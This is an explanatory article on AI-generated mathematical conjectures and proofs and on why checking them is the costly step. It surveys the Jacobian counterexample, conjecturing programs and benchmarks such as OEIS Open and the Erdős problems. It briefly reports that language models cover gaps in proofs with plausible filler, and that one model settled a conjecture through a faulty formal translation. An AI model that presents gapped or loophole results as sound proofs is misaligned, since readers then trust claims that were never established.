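# Cheap AI conjectures and expensive verification in mathematics and science

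## Finding an answer and checking it

Mathematicians and scientists propose claims and then check whether they are right. For most of history people did both, and both were slow. AI systems, chiefly large language models, now write conjectures, proofs and scientific hypotheses faster than anyone can check them. How useful this output is depends on how long it takes to check, which ranges from a few seconds with a calculator to years of clinical research.

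A conjecture is a mathematical statement that some mathematicians believe but nobody has proved or disproved. The closest equivalent in the experimental sciences is a hypothesis, a proposed explanation or prediction that observation could contradict. A proof shows that a conjecture is true by a chain of logical steps, each following from earlier ones, that ends at the statement. A single counterexample, meaning a case in which a general statement fails, is enough to disprove that statement.

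All of these start out as candidates, which have been proposed but not yet checked. The generator is the person, search program or AI model that produces a candidate. The checker is the person, program or experiment that determines whether the candidate is right. Some candidates come with a certificate, which is extra material that lets the checker confirm the claim without repeating the search.

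A proof assistant is software for writing proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. Lean, a popular one, dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, accepts or rejects the steps.

### Why checking usually looks easier

Most people learn from puzzles that checking an answer is easier than finding one. A hard sudoku can take an evening to solve, but a filled-in one takes a minute to check. As the mathematician Anthony Bonato points out in *The P vs NP problem*, the reader scans the rows, columns and three-by-three boxes for a missing or repeated digit. In an example from the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem*, someone who hears that 13,717,421 is the product of two smaller numbers may not know whether to believe it, but can check with a calculator once given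 the factors 3607 and 3803.

Computer scientists make this idea precise with the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Stephen Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* (2022), the official description of the problem, defines NP through a checking relation R. The answer for an input w is yes exactly when R(w, y) is true for some string y no longer than a fixed power of the length of w. A computer must also be able to test R in "polynomial time", meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. To show that a number a is composite, for example, y can be any number between 1 and a that divides a, such as 3607 when a is 13,717,421.

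The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it. A question with no known fast method may still turn out to be in P. For example, computer scientists eventually found a fast way to decide whether a number is composite. The method does not reveal the factors, and finding those still seems to be hard.

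Formal mathematical proofs fit the same pattern. A computer can check one in polynomial time, and Cook notes that if P equaled NP, a computer could also find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A recent case shows how greatly finding an answer and checking it can differ in difficulty. On the night of 19–20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false, and gave a formula. In the post, which Smithsonian Magazine reproduces in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for asking about the problem, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final.

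The conjecture is about polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map takes three numbers x, y and z and returns three numbers, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. At any point, the rates at which each output changes with each input form a three-by-three grid, and a standard formula turns this grid into a single number, the Jacobian determinant. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different outputs.

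In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse, a second map that sends every output back to its input. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new blog, 2026), Terence Tao restated the question as whether a polynomial map that is reversible near every point is reversible as a whole.

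Alpöge's map has these three outputs:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, the map must send two different points to the same place. Take (0, 0, −1/4) first. With x and y both zero, almost everything drops out and the outputs are (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the outputs are

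F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The two points land together, and no inverse could send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both of them. (A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), lands there too.)

The last step is to compute the determinant. On the plane where x = 0, the rows of the grid are (3yz + 7y³, 8y, 1), (3z + 12y², 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so the determinant is 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2. Away from that plane the nine entries are longer, but every term containing x, y or z cancels and the determinant is still −2. *Jacobian conjecture solution*, on the blog Quantum Calculus, gives a few lines of code for the algebra program Mathematica that carry out the whole check.

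Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had already been checked in the proof assistant Lean by the time he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) then confirmed it in a different proof assistant, Isabelle. The paper also shows that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every dimension above three. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

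The map was harder to find. It has degree seven, meaning that its largest term multiplies seven variables together, counting repeats, so its determinant could have had degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 for all three outputs. Tao concluded that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such a map.

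Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985, later looked for a way to reach Alpöge's map without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he starts from the third output x + x²y + x³z, takes the simplest option at each step, and reaches essentially the same map after a few pages of school-level algebra and calculus. This is weak evidence that the map was easy to find before it was known, because van den Essen already had the answer. His starting point came from a former student's observation that Alpöge's third output splits into two factors.

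Van den Essen wrote in September that it was still unclear how Claude had found the map, but nobody needed to know that to check it. When an answer can be checked on its own, the reliability of its source doesn't matter, so the formula would refute the conjecture even if a random number generator had produced it.

### Where checking is the expensive part

The check was this easy because the conjecture was false, so a single map was enough to refute it. A proof would have had to cover every polynomial map the conjecture covered. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both eminent twentieth-century mathematicians, each claimed to have one, but both proofs contained subtle errors, as the mathematician Melissa Lee recounts in the Monash Lens article *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. One answer to a question can therefore be much harder to check than the other.

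Complexity theory has a counterpart to this. You can show that a logical formula is not always true by giving one assignment of true and false to its variables that makes it false. Cook notes that if every formula that is always true had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Complexity theorists generally believe the two classes differ, so they doubt that every such formula has a short proof.

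A long proof in prose takes a lot of work to check because its author leaves steps for the reader to fill in, and any of them can contain an error. Roytburg says it takes months to convince experts of a great proof. Machine-written prose may be even harder to check. Buzzard complained in July 2026 that language models cover gaps in an argument with plausible filler, and that a model, unlike a colleague, has no reputation to lose by doing so. A proof's author can spare readers most of this work by formalizing the proof, which means translating it into a proof assistant's language. The translation also takes work, and someone must still confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question.

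Sometimes a universal claim is supported only by examples. Lee reports that computations have confirmed the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture for polynomials up to degree 100. This rules out any small counterexample, but infinitely many degrees remain, and more computing of the same sort cannot check them all.

Outside mathematics, scientists usually check an answer by experiment. If an AI model predicts a new crystal with some useful property, a computer can estimate whether the crystal would be stable, but that estimate is itself a prediction. A laboratory still has to make the crystal and measure it. A failed attempt is hard to interpret, because the chemists may have used the wrong recipe for a material that can exist.

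A claim about what causes a disease takes even longer to check. Patients may share the suspected cause for some unrelated reason, so researchers try to change the cause and see what happens. Where that would be unethical, they combine evidence from many observational studies. Someone who proposes such a hypothesis cannot attach a certificate to it, because the evidence that would confirm it has yet to be gathered.

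The times in the following table are orders of magnitude, and the laboratory and clinical ones vary most.

| Kind of claim | What counts as a check | Who or what does it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled-in sudoku, factored number | Scan for missing or repeated digits; multiply the factors | Anyone, or a calculator | Seconds to minutes |
| Explicit counterexample, such as Alpöge's map | Compute the determinant and compare two outputs | Algebra software, or a patient person with a pencil | Seconds by computer, an hour or so by hand |
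| Proof in a proof assistant's language | Confirm every step, and confirm that the formal statement is the intended one | The kernel for the steps, a mathematician for the statement | Seconds to hours for the steps; longer for an intricate statement |
| Long proof in prose | Follow the argument and fill in what the author left out | Specialists in the field | Weeks to months, sometimes years |
| Universal claim with only examples behind it | One failure refutes it; only a proof confirms it | A search program for failures, a prover for the rest | Often seconds per example; no upper limit for confirmation |
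| Predicted material | Make it, identify it, measure the property | A laboratory | Weeks to months |
| Cause of a disease | Change the cause and compare outcomes, or combine observational studies | Clinicians and epidemiologists | Years |

### The labour of writing as a limit

Slow checking was less of a problem when people wrote the candidate answers. A mathematician who needs a year to write a fifty-page proof can send colleagues only about one a year to check. The year of work is also weak evidence of care, since few people spend that long on an argument they have not thought about. A language model can write fifty pages in minutes, so writing time no longer does much to limit how many proofs need checking, and a proof's length is little evidence of care.

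In March 2026, Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "AI has driven the cost of idea generation down to almost zero," as quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. Tao said the bottleneck is now verifying and evaluating the thousands of theories that people can generate for a single scientific problem.

Mathematics listings have already grown sharply on arXiv, a preprint server where mathematicians post papers before journals have reviewed them. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 mathematics entries from January to August 2026, a third more than in the same months of 2025. They compared this with a weighted mix of other arXiv fields that had closely tracked mathematics until the end of 2025. The actual count was about 12% higher than the 42,113 entries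 the mix predicted. The share of authors with at least ten papers in those eight months rose from 0.21% to 0.49%. The timing is consistent with AI being the cause, but these counts cannot establish that it was.

More direct evidence comes from authors' own statements. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, used an AI model to look for disclosures of AI use in all 32,944 mathematics submissions from 1 March to 20 August 2026. The share of papers disclosing AI use rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in the first twenty days of August. Much of the disclosed use was help with language, but the share of papers reporting a substantive mathematical contribution by AI also rose, from 1.39% to 14.09%. These figures exclude undisclosed use, and some of the rise may be due to authors disclosing their use more often.

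Extra candidates are little burden when a computer can check them. A program can test ten thousand proposed counterexamples like Alpöge's overnight and discard the failures. The papers that Jin and colleagues found are mostly of a different kind. In 1,225 of them, the authors reported that AI had helped construct a proof, and in only 427 that it had helped with formalization or verification. Even if all 427 are among the 1,225, nearly 800 papers had AI help with a proof and reported none with checking it. A specialist has to read those proofs line by line unless the authors formalized them by other means.

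## Programs that generate mathematical conjectures

Davila (2024), in *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti*, recalls that Hao Wang's Program II generated a large number of formulas in propositional logic in the late 1950s, and that the hard part was finding the few of any mathematical interest. Later conjecturing programs propose statements in different ways, but they all need a way to discard most of them.

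### Graffiti and the Dalmatian rule

In 1984, Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, one of the first and most influential of these programs, according to *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023). Most of its conjectures are about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with some pairs joined by lines (edges). An invariant is a number that depends only on which vertices are joined. Examples are the number of vertices n and the minimum degree δ, the smallest number of edges at any vertex. The independence number α is the size of the largest set of vertices in which no two are joined. The matching number μ is the size of the largest set of edges in which no two share a vertex.

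Graffiti stores a collection of graphs and tries inequalities such as I ≤ J, I ≤ J + K and I + J ≤ K + L, where each letter is a graph invariant or the number 1. It discards an inequality as soon as one stored graph violates it. Far too many inequalities still remain, because each true one implies many weaker ones, as I ≤ J implies I ≤ J + 1.

Fajtlowicz's remedy was the Dalmatian rule, under which the program keeps a new inequality only if it holds for every stored graph and is sharper than all the earlier ones on at least one of them. For example, a new upper bound f on α must satisfy f(G) ≥ α(G) for every stored graph G and be smaller than every bound already kept for at least one G. The program drops an old bound when a new one makes it redundant.

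These four graphs are enough to show the rule at work:

| Graph | n | δ | μ | α | Regular? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-cycle: five vertices in a ring | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| K4: four vertices, all joined to each other | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| K3,3: two groups of three, each vertex joined to the whole other group | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| K1,3: a star with one centre and three outer vertices | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |

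The program rejects the candidate α ≤ μ because it fails on the star, where α is 3 and μ is 1. The candidate α ≤ n − μ gives 3, 2, 3 and 3 on the four graphs. None of these values is less than α, so the program keeps it. It then rejects α ≤ n, which is true but weaker on every graph. The next candidate, α ≤ n − δ, gives 3, 1, 3 and 3. This bound is tighter on K4, so the program keeps it and drops α ≤ n − μ, which is no tighter on any graph in the table.

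That last decision depends on which graphs are in the table. For example, joining two vertices and attaching two new vertices to each gives a graph with n = 6, δ = 1, μ = 2 and α = 4. Here n − μ equals α, while n − δ is 5. If the table had included this graph, both bounds would have been kept. The rule measures what an inequality adds to the current examples and the earlier inequalities, and both can change.

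Graffiti also has no natural stopping point. More complicated formulas keep yielding new inequalities that pass, so users set a time limit or stop once each stored graph has at least one kept bound that is exact for it.

Some of Graffiti's conjectures went unproved for decades. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, proved one that Graffiti generated in 1996. The conjecture bounds the number of leaves that a spanning tree of a graph can have. A spanning tree is a branching network that reaches every vertex of the graph without forming a loop.

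### Fitting a bound with TxGraffiti

Davila has been developing TxGraffiti, a successor to Graffiti, since 2016. Graffiti builds formulas and tests them one by one, whereas TxGraffiti starts from a fixed form of inequality and calculates the best numbers to put in it.

The program's evidence is a table with one row for each graph and one column for each invariant or yes-or-no property. The research version holds a few hundred graphs, which Davila picked because they are extreme cases or counterexamples to earlier conjectures. Filling in the table takes 30 to 60 minutes, and each query then takes a few minutes.

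Suppose the user wants an upper bound on α in terms of μ for regular graphs, whose vertices all have the same number of edges. The program looks for numbers m and b such that α ≤ mμ + b holds in every row for a regular graph and the total gap between the two sides is as small as possible. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

The three regular graphs in the small table above give the constraints 2m + b ≥ 2, 2m + b ≥ 1 and 3m + b ≥ 3. The total gap is 7m + 3b − 6. Since 7m + 3b equals 2(2m + b) + (3m + b), it is at least 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, with equality only when m = 1 and b = 0. These values minimize the gap, so the program outputs the conjecture that α ≤ μ for regular graphs.

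If the calculation also includes the star, the best line is flat and the program proposes α ≤ 3, which is true of these four graphs but false in general. TxGraffiti avoids many such useless bounds by repeating the calculation for every property in the table.

The program ranks its proposals by touch number, the number of graphs on which the two sides are equal. Here α ≤ μ has touch number 2, because α = μ = 2 on the 5-cycle and α = μ = 3 on K3,3, but α = 1 and μ = 2 on K4. The program then goes down the ranking and keeps each bound that is exact on some graph where no bound already kept is exact. It also keeps a bound that is exact on the same graphs as an earlier one, as an alternative description of them, and discards the rest.

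The conjecture α ≤ μ turned out to be true for every regular graph with at least one edge, and the proof is short. Let each vertex have r edges, and let I be a largest independent set. No edge joins two vertices of I, so for any subset S of I, the vertices in S have r|S| distinct edges, all leading to neighbours outside I. Each neighbour is on at most r of these edges, so S has at least |S| neighbours. Since this holds for every subset S of I, Hall's theorem implies that each vertex of I can be paired with a different neighbour. The edges joining these pairs form a matching with α edges, so μ is at least α.

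No polynomial-time method is known for finding α in a general graph, but μ can be computed in polynomial time, so the result gives a quick way to find an upper limit on α for any regular graph. Mathematicians also found a version that covers irregular graphs. According to Davila, every connected graph with at least two vertices satisfies δα ≤ Δμ, where Δ is the largest number of edges at a vertex. For the star, which violates the simpler inequality, both sides equal 3 (1 × 3 and 3 × 1).

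### Matching digits with the Ramanujan Machine

The Ramanujan Machine, by Raayoni and colleagues, looks for formulas for constants such as π and e. Many of them are continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction. Here is one of the kind it searches for:

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …))))

Cutting this off after one, two, three, four and five whole numbers gives 3, 2.75, 2.7222, 2.71875 and 2.71833. The value of e is 2.71828 to five decimal places.

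One of the program's two search methods makes a list of simple expressions containing the constant and another list of continued fractions that follow simple patterns. It calculates each entry to a modest number of digits, looks for values that appear on both lists, and recalculates the matches to many more digits. The recalculation is essential because many of the first matches can be coincidences. Two lists of a million numbers between 0 and 1 make a trillion pairs, and about a hundred or two of those would agree to ten decimal places by chance, while a chance match to fifty places is very unlikely. The other method adjusts the numbers in a formula step by step to bring its value closer to the constant.

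Even fifty matching digits do not prove a formula, and numerical evidence has misled mathematicians before. But each extra digit takes little computation to check and rules out most of the remaining coincidental matches. Davila notes that mathematicians have since proved whole families of the machine's formulas and generalized many of them.

### Adding a search for counterexamples

The best way to test a conjecture about graphs is to look for a graph that violates it, since there are no extra digits to compute as there are for a numerical formula. AutoGraphiX, which dates from the late 1990s, searches for such graphs by adding, removing and moving edges to make a chosen combination of invariants as large or as small as possible. The extreme graphs it finds are used both to suggest conjectures and to test them.

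*AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) combines a version of TxGraffiti's generator, which works from a small table of graphs, with a much larger search. A filter then removes conjectures that follow from a list of 559 known relations. For example, a classical result states that a graph's vertex connectivity κ is at most its edge connectivity λ, which is at most its minimum degree δ, so the filter removes κ ≤ ½λ + ½δ.

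The program tests each remaining conjecture against 348,207 stored graphs, including every connected graph with two to nine vertices. It then tests the survivors on randomly generated graphs and uses several search algorithms to look for counterexamples. It adds any counterexample to the small table and runs the generator again. The loop ends when a round finds no new counterexamples.

In one trial round, the generator made 3,959 conjectures and the tests refuted 1,249 of them. Stored and random graphs refuted 1,243, and the search algorithms refuted only six, though Pastorek had not tuned them.

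The main run was split into five jobs, which ended with 8,281 surviving conjectures. Pastorek then tested each job's survivors on the counterexamples that the other jobs had found, and 1,413 failed. Fewer than 3,000 further graphs were therefore enough to refute about a sixth of the conjectures that had passed every earlier test. These graphs were unusually demanding, since each had already refuted at least one conjecture, but the result still shows that passing the earlier tests was clearly weak evidence of truth.

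Removing duplicates left 6,522 conjectures. The whole project used 1.22 years of processor time, or just over an hour and a half on one core for each remaining conjecture.

Pastorek examined the 100 survivors with the highest touch numbers. An automatic classification found that 49 were known results, two followed from stronger survivors, and one had an unnecessary condition. It labelled the other 48 promising, which means only that nothing showed them to be trivial or false. Pastorek read the supposedly new statements and found that many were trivial or true only by definition. One was that a graph whose radius is at most k is connected, but radius is defined only for connected graphs.

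Pastorek did prove two new and less obvious conjectures by hand. One is that in a regular graph the annihilation number is at most the edge-cover number. The annihilation number is the largest k for which the k smallest degrees add up to no more than the number of edges. If n vertices each have r edges, the graph has rn/2 edges, so k is at most n/2. The edge-cover number is the size of the smallest set of edges that reaches every vertex, which is at least n/2 because each edge reaches only two vertices. Pastorek says that neither result is deep.

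AutoGraphForge can also translate conjectures into Lean and pass them to AI models that write proofs. By September 2026 these models had proved only trivial test statements, such as that a graph's minimum degree is at most its maximum degree, and Pastorek had not yet run them on the 6,522 surviving conjectures.

### Guiding agents with the history of theorems

All these programs need someone to choose the invariants or the form of the formula in advance. A language model can read papers and propose conjectures about anything in them, so it has an enormous number to choose from. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, posted in November, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) try to narrow that choice by having the model study how earlier theorems developed from one another.

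An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools over many steps, starts from one paper and follows citations back to earlier work and forward to later work. For each relevant theorem, it records the setting, the assumptions and the conclusion. When one theorem builds on another, it also records what changed and what new idea made the change possible. These records form a network called a Theorem Evolution Graph. The agent uses this network to find a possible next step, checks whether someone has already taken it, and submits one conjecture.

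The experiment used 30 starting papers. For each paper, one agent built a network to produce a conjecture, and another produced one by any method. Both agents used Claude Opus 5.5 and were limited to $7 and one hour. Another AI model then refereed each conjecture for clarity, correctness, novelty, difficulty and significance, and a different model checked any serious objection. Three AI judges saw these findings with the two conjectures for each paper and chose the one they thought would contribute more to its field. They compared each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same in both.

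The judges preferred the network conjecture in 50 of the 90 comparisons and the unguided one in 29, with 11 ties. They rated the network conjectures higher for significance, ambition and insight, but favoured the unguided ones for plausibility by 84 judgements to 39. The method seems to produce bolder conjectures that are less likely to be true.

The overall preference is less certain than it looks, because three judges' verdicts on the same pair are not independent. Counting each of the 30 papers once raises the p-value from 0.02 to 0.13, so a difference this large would not be very surprising if the method had no effect. A mathematician who compared the conjectures for 12 papers, without knowing which agent had written them, preferred the network version for eight. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time.

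One pair of conjectures shows how the network can help. In Wythoff Nim, two players take tokens from two piles, and the golden ratio determines which positions are losing. The starting paper proved that relabeling finitely many positions as wins or losses changes the pattern of losing positions far out only by a whole-number shift. Both agents tried to extend this result to a family of related games and found that whole-number shifts failed. The unguided agent went back to the original game and proposed a narrower refinement. The other followed citations to a 2009 paper in which a fractional shift worked for some of the related games. It then conjectured a rule for all of them and checked it on random examples. The judges preferred this second conjecture.

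In further tests, agents received the same papers and differed only in whether they built a network. The results favored the agents that built one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody has yet proved any of the conjectures, so the grades measure how good they look to the judges.

### Testing proof search on OEIS conjectures

A larger test has measured how many ordinary open conjectures AI can now settle. The conjectures come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of whole-number sequences and their known and suspected properties. *Prove or Disprove* describes earlier computer scans of the database for relations between sequences, from which the author published only the conjectures that seemed most surprising.

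Tsoukalas and colleagues began with 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS. They asked Google's Gemini model to choose 500 that were interesting, nontrivial, not famous, and suited to automated proof. They dropped eight for technical reasons and had an AI agent translate the other 492 into Lean. As a safeguard, the proving system first had to show that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms of the sequence. AlphaProof Nexus settled 44 of the conjectures.

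In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, turned the same 492 statements into a public test for language models. A model passes on a conjecture if it proves or disproves it in Lean.

Accepting both proofs and disproofs matters because nobody knows in advance which conjectures are true. If only proofs counted, every false conjecture would be an impossible task, and a model's score would depend partly on how many false conjectures the test contained. Some other tests require finding an object with certain properties, even though such an object may not exist. Adamczewski cites an estimate that 10–40% of the problems in one such test have no solution. Accepting a proof of the negation makes every conjecture solvable in principle, except any that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

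One of the disproofs concerns a 2018 conjecture by Zhi-Wei Sun that every whole number above 1 is the sum of two squares and two numbers from the list 1, 3, 10, 35, 126 and so on. The model found, at a cost of $7, that 800,322,180 is not such a sum. Only the first 16 numbers on the list are small enough to use, which leaves 136 possible pairs. Subtracting both numbers in any pair from 800,322,180 leaves a number with a prime factor of the form 4k + 3 that appears an odd number of times, and no such number is a sum of two squares.

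The results are from August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture in the full set, except the last two, which attempted only a random sample of 100, with a higher spending limit.

| Model | Conjectures attempted | Limit for each | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | $200 | 44% |
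| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | $200 | 43% |

Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures with simple tools, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus had. Spending ten times as much on each conjecture raised the share settled by roughly ten percentage points. Neither a more elaborate agent nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers made a difference.

The conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 settled cost $10 each on average, excluding failed attempts. Most of the 345 failed attempts reached the spending limit. If all of them had, the full run would have cost about $18,700, or $127 per conjecture settled. That is still cheap for a worthwhile research result.

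Some of the results don't answer the original question. When Adamczewski shared them with OEIS contributors in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), one reader pointed to a conjecture that a sequence has a value for every positive n. The model had "disproved" it using n = 0, which the Lean translation also allowed. By then AI had settled 160 of the 492 statements across all of Adamczewski's runs, but nobody had checked every translation. Adamczewski advised treating anything settled for less than $5 with suspicion, since a faulty translation is often easy to prove or disprove.

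### Why a true conjecture may be worthless

Another of the OEIS conjectures, from 2025, concerns a sequence a(n) built from two linked recurrences. It says that for every k ≥ 2, the k-th smallest prime factor of a(n), counted with multiplicity, eventually follows a repeating pattern as n increases. The conjecture, which sounds like a hidden regularity, is true because a(n) is divisible by 2 at least n − 4 times, so the k-th prime factor is eventually always 2. A model proved this for $6, and the conjecture is of little further interest once the reason is clear.

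TxGraffiti has produced conjectures with the same weakness. One is that in a connected graph with at most three edges at each vertex, the total domination number is at least two thirds of the Randić index. The total domination number is the size of the smallest set of vertices that includes a neighbour of every vertex, and the Randić index is a sum over the edges that chemists also use. Davila's proof shows that if such a graph has n vertices, its total domination number is at least n/3 and its Randić index is at most n/2. The inequality is correct, but it follows from comparing each quantity separately with n.

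Programs can't yet reliably detect whether a conjecture is interesting, so they score features that tend to go with interest. A bound with a high touch number, for example, is often exact. But mathematicians are also most likely to have found such bounds already, which may be why about half of Pastorek's top 100 were known. A novelty filter detects only known results that are on its list or follow from it by simple steps.

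Simpler formulas also tend to make more useful conjectures. A formula with enough terms can fit any table of data. Pastorek's example is a bound on α that combines three invariants with the coefficients 0.31, 0.42 and −0.07. TxGraffiti's website uses one invariant at a time by default, because specialists often found longer formulas harder to interpret and less likely to suggest a proof.

Asking AI models which conjecture is more significant covers more of what mathematicians care about, but researchers have little to check the answers against. In the experiment by Kambhamettu and colleagues, the majority of the AI judges agreed with the mathematician on nine of 12 papers, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

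The choice of problems also affects how impressive a success rate is. Gemini deliberately left famous problems out of the OEIS set. One prolific contributor, Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and for 47% of them the database entry lists no outside references. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, instead uses 68 open problems that Bloom, a mathematician, chose for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them at $300 per problem. Older models had settled a far larger share of the OEIS conjectures for less money. This gap may not last, since Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that more than 700 proofs released by OpenAI included solutions to many of the 68 problems.

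Sometimes a conjecture is valuable because of the work it prompts. One conjecture from TxGraffiti concerns zero forcing, a process in which some vertices of a graph start out blue and the rest white, and a blue vertex with exactly one white neighbour turns that neighbour blue. The zero forcing number Z is the smallest number of starting blue vertices that can turn the whole graph blue. The conjecture says that Z ≤ α + 1, where α is the independence number, for every connected graph with at most three edges at each vertex, except K4. It was still open when Davila described it, but mathematicians had proved it for one important family of graphs. They had also shown that almost all graphs with exactly three edges at each vertex satisfy the weaker bound Z ≤ α + 2, and had found infinitely many for which Z = α + 1.

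## AI-written proofs of open problems and how often they are right

A list of open problems that an AI system has solved shows little about how good the system is, because it omits the problems the system failed to solve. Ten solutions could come from twelve attempts or from ten thousand. Calculating the success rate also requires the denominator, which is the total number of problems or attempts.

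Companies often don't report how many problems their AI systems attempted. For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" in August 2026. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that OpenAI gave a price for each solution, less than $2,000, but not the number of problems on which it had spent that much without finding a solution. A writer at the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. If each failure also cost $2,000, the total cost per solution would have been about $40,000 at a 5% success rate and about $200,000 at 1%.

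Several studies report totals as well as successes, but they measure two different rates. The success rate is the share of attempted problems that a system solves. The base rate is the share of its finished proofs that are right before anyone filters them. The two are equal if the system offers one proof for every problem. A system that usually offers no proof can solve very few problems and still be right most of the time when it does offer one. People need the success rate to decide whether to try a system on a problem, and the base rate to judge how likely its proofs are to be right before they read them.

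### Gemini's answers to 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed a huge number of problems, and Thomas Bloom collects them on a website that lists which are still open. Erdős worded some of them unclearly, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). During 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, before the wave of AI solutions, 111 problems changed status on the site from open to solved, or five or six a month. Some of those solutions were already years old.

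*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic attempt on 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. Aletheia, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini model, worked through them between 2 and 9 December 2025. An AI checker then read the answers, which were in ordinary mathematical prose, and passed 212 of them. Human experts could grade 200 of these. They judged 137 flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

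The other 50 were valid answers to some other reading of the problem. The reading can change the answer, as it did in a different project for one part of Problem 741 on Bloom's site. The problem involves the density of a set of whole numbers, meaning the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. As N grows, this share may settle at a limit (the exact density) or keep swinging up and down. If it keeps swinging, the set still has an upper density, the highest level to which the share keeps returning, and a lower density, the lowest such level. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus disproved this part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. It is still open for lower density.

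The AI checker rejected 70% of Aletheia's answers, but among the rest, experts still found about two flawed proofs for every valid one. Only 13 proofs answered the intended question, about one in every 15 graded. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left five apparently new solutions, or one for every 40 proofs graded. The 13 answers represent 1.9% of the 700 conjectures, and the five new ones 0.7%. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

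These figures don't show how often Aletheia is right overall, because the experts graded only the answers the checker had passed, and nobody knows how many of the other 488 were right.

AlphaProof Nexus had a similar success rate on a related set. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it on 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős problems, and it settled nine, or 2.5%. Lean had checked every step, so the experts did not have to weed out flawed proofs like the earlier 137. Interpretation was still a problem because some of the 353 statements were parts or variants of a larger question. Adamczewski and Bloom say the nine proofs unambiguously resolved only four Erdős problems.

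### First Proof

An AI model's failure on an open problem is hard to interpret, because the problem may be far too hard for anyone to solve. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, avoids this by using questions that its contributors have already answered but not yet published. The answer to each question and the length of its proof are known, and no AI model can have seen the answer or the proof.

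The first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, was informal. The organisers posted the problems, let anyone work on them for a week, then released the solutions without grading any attempts. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it judged that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had also believed its proof for the second problem, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

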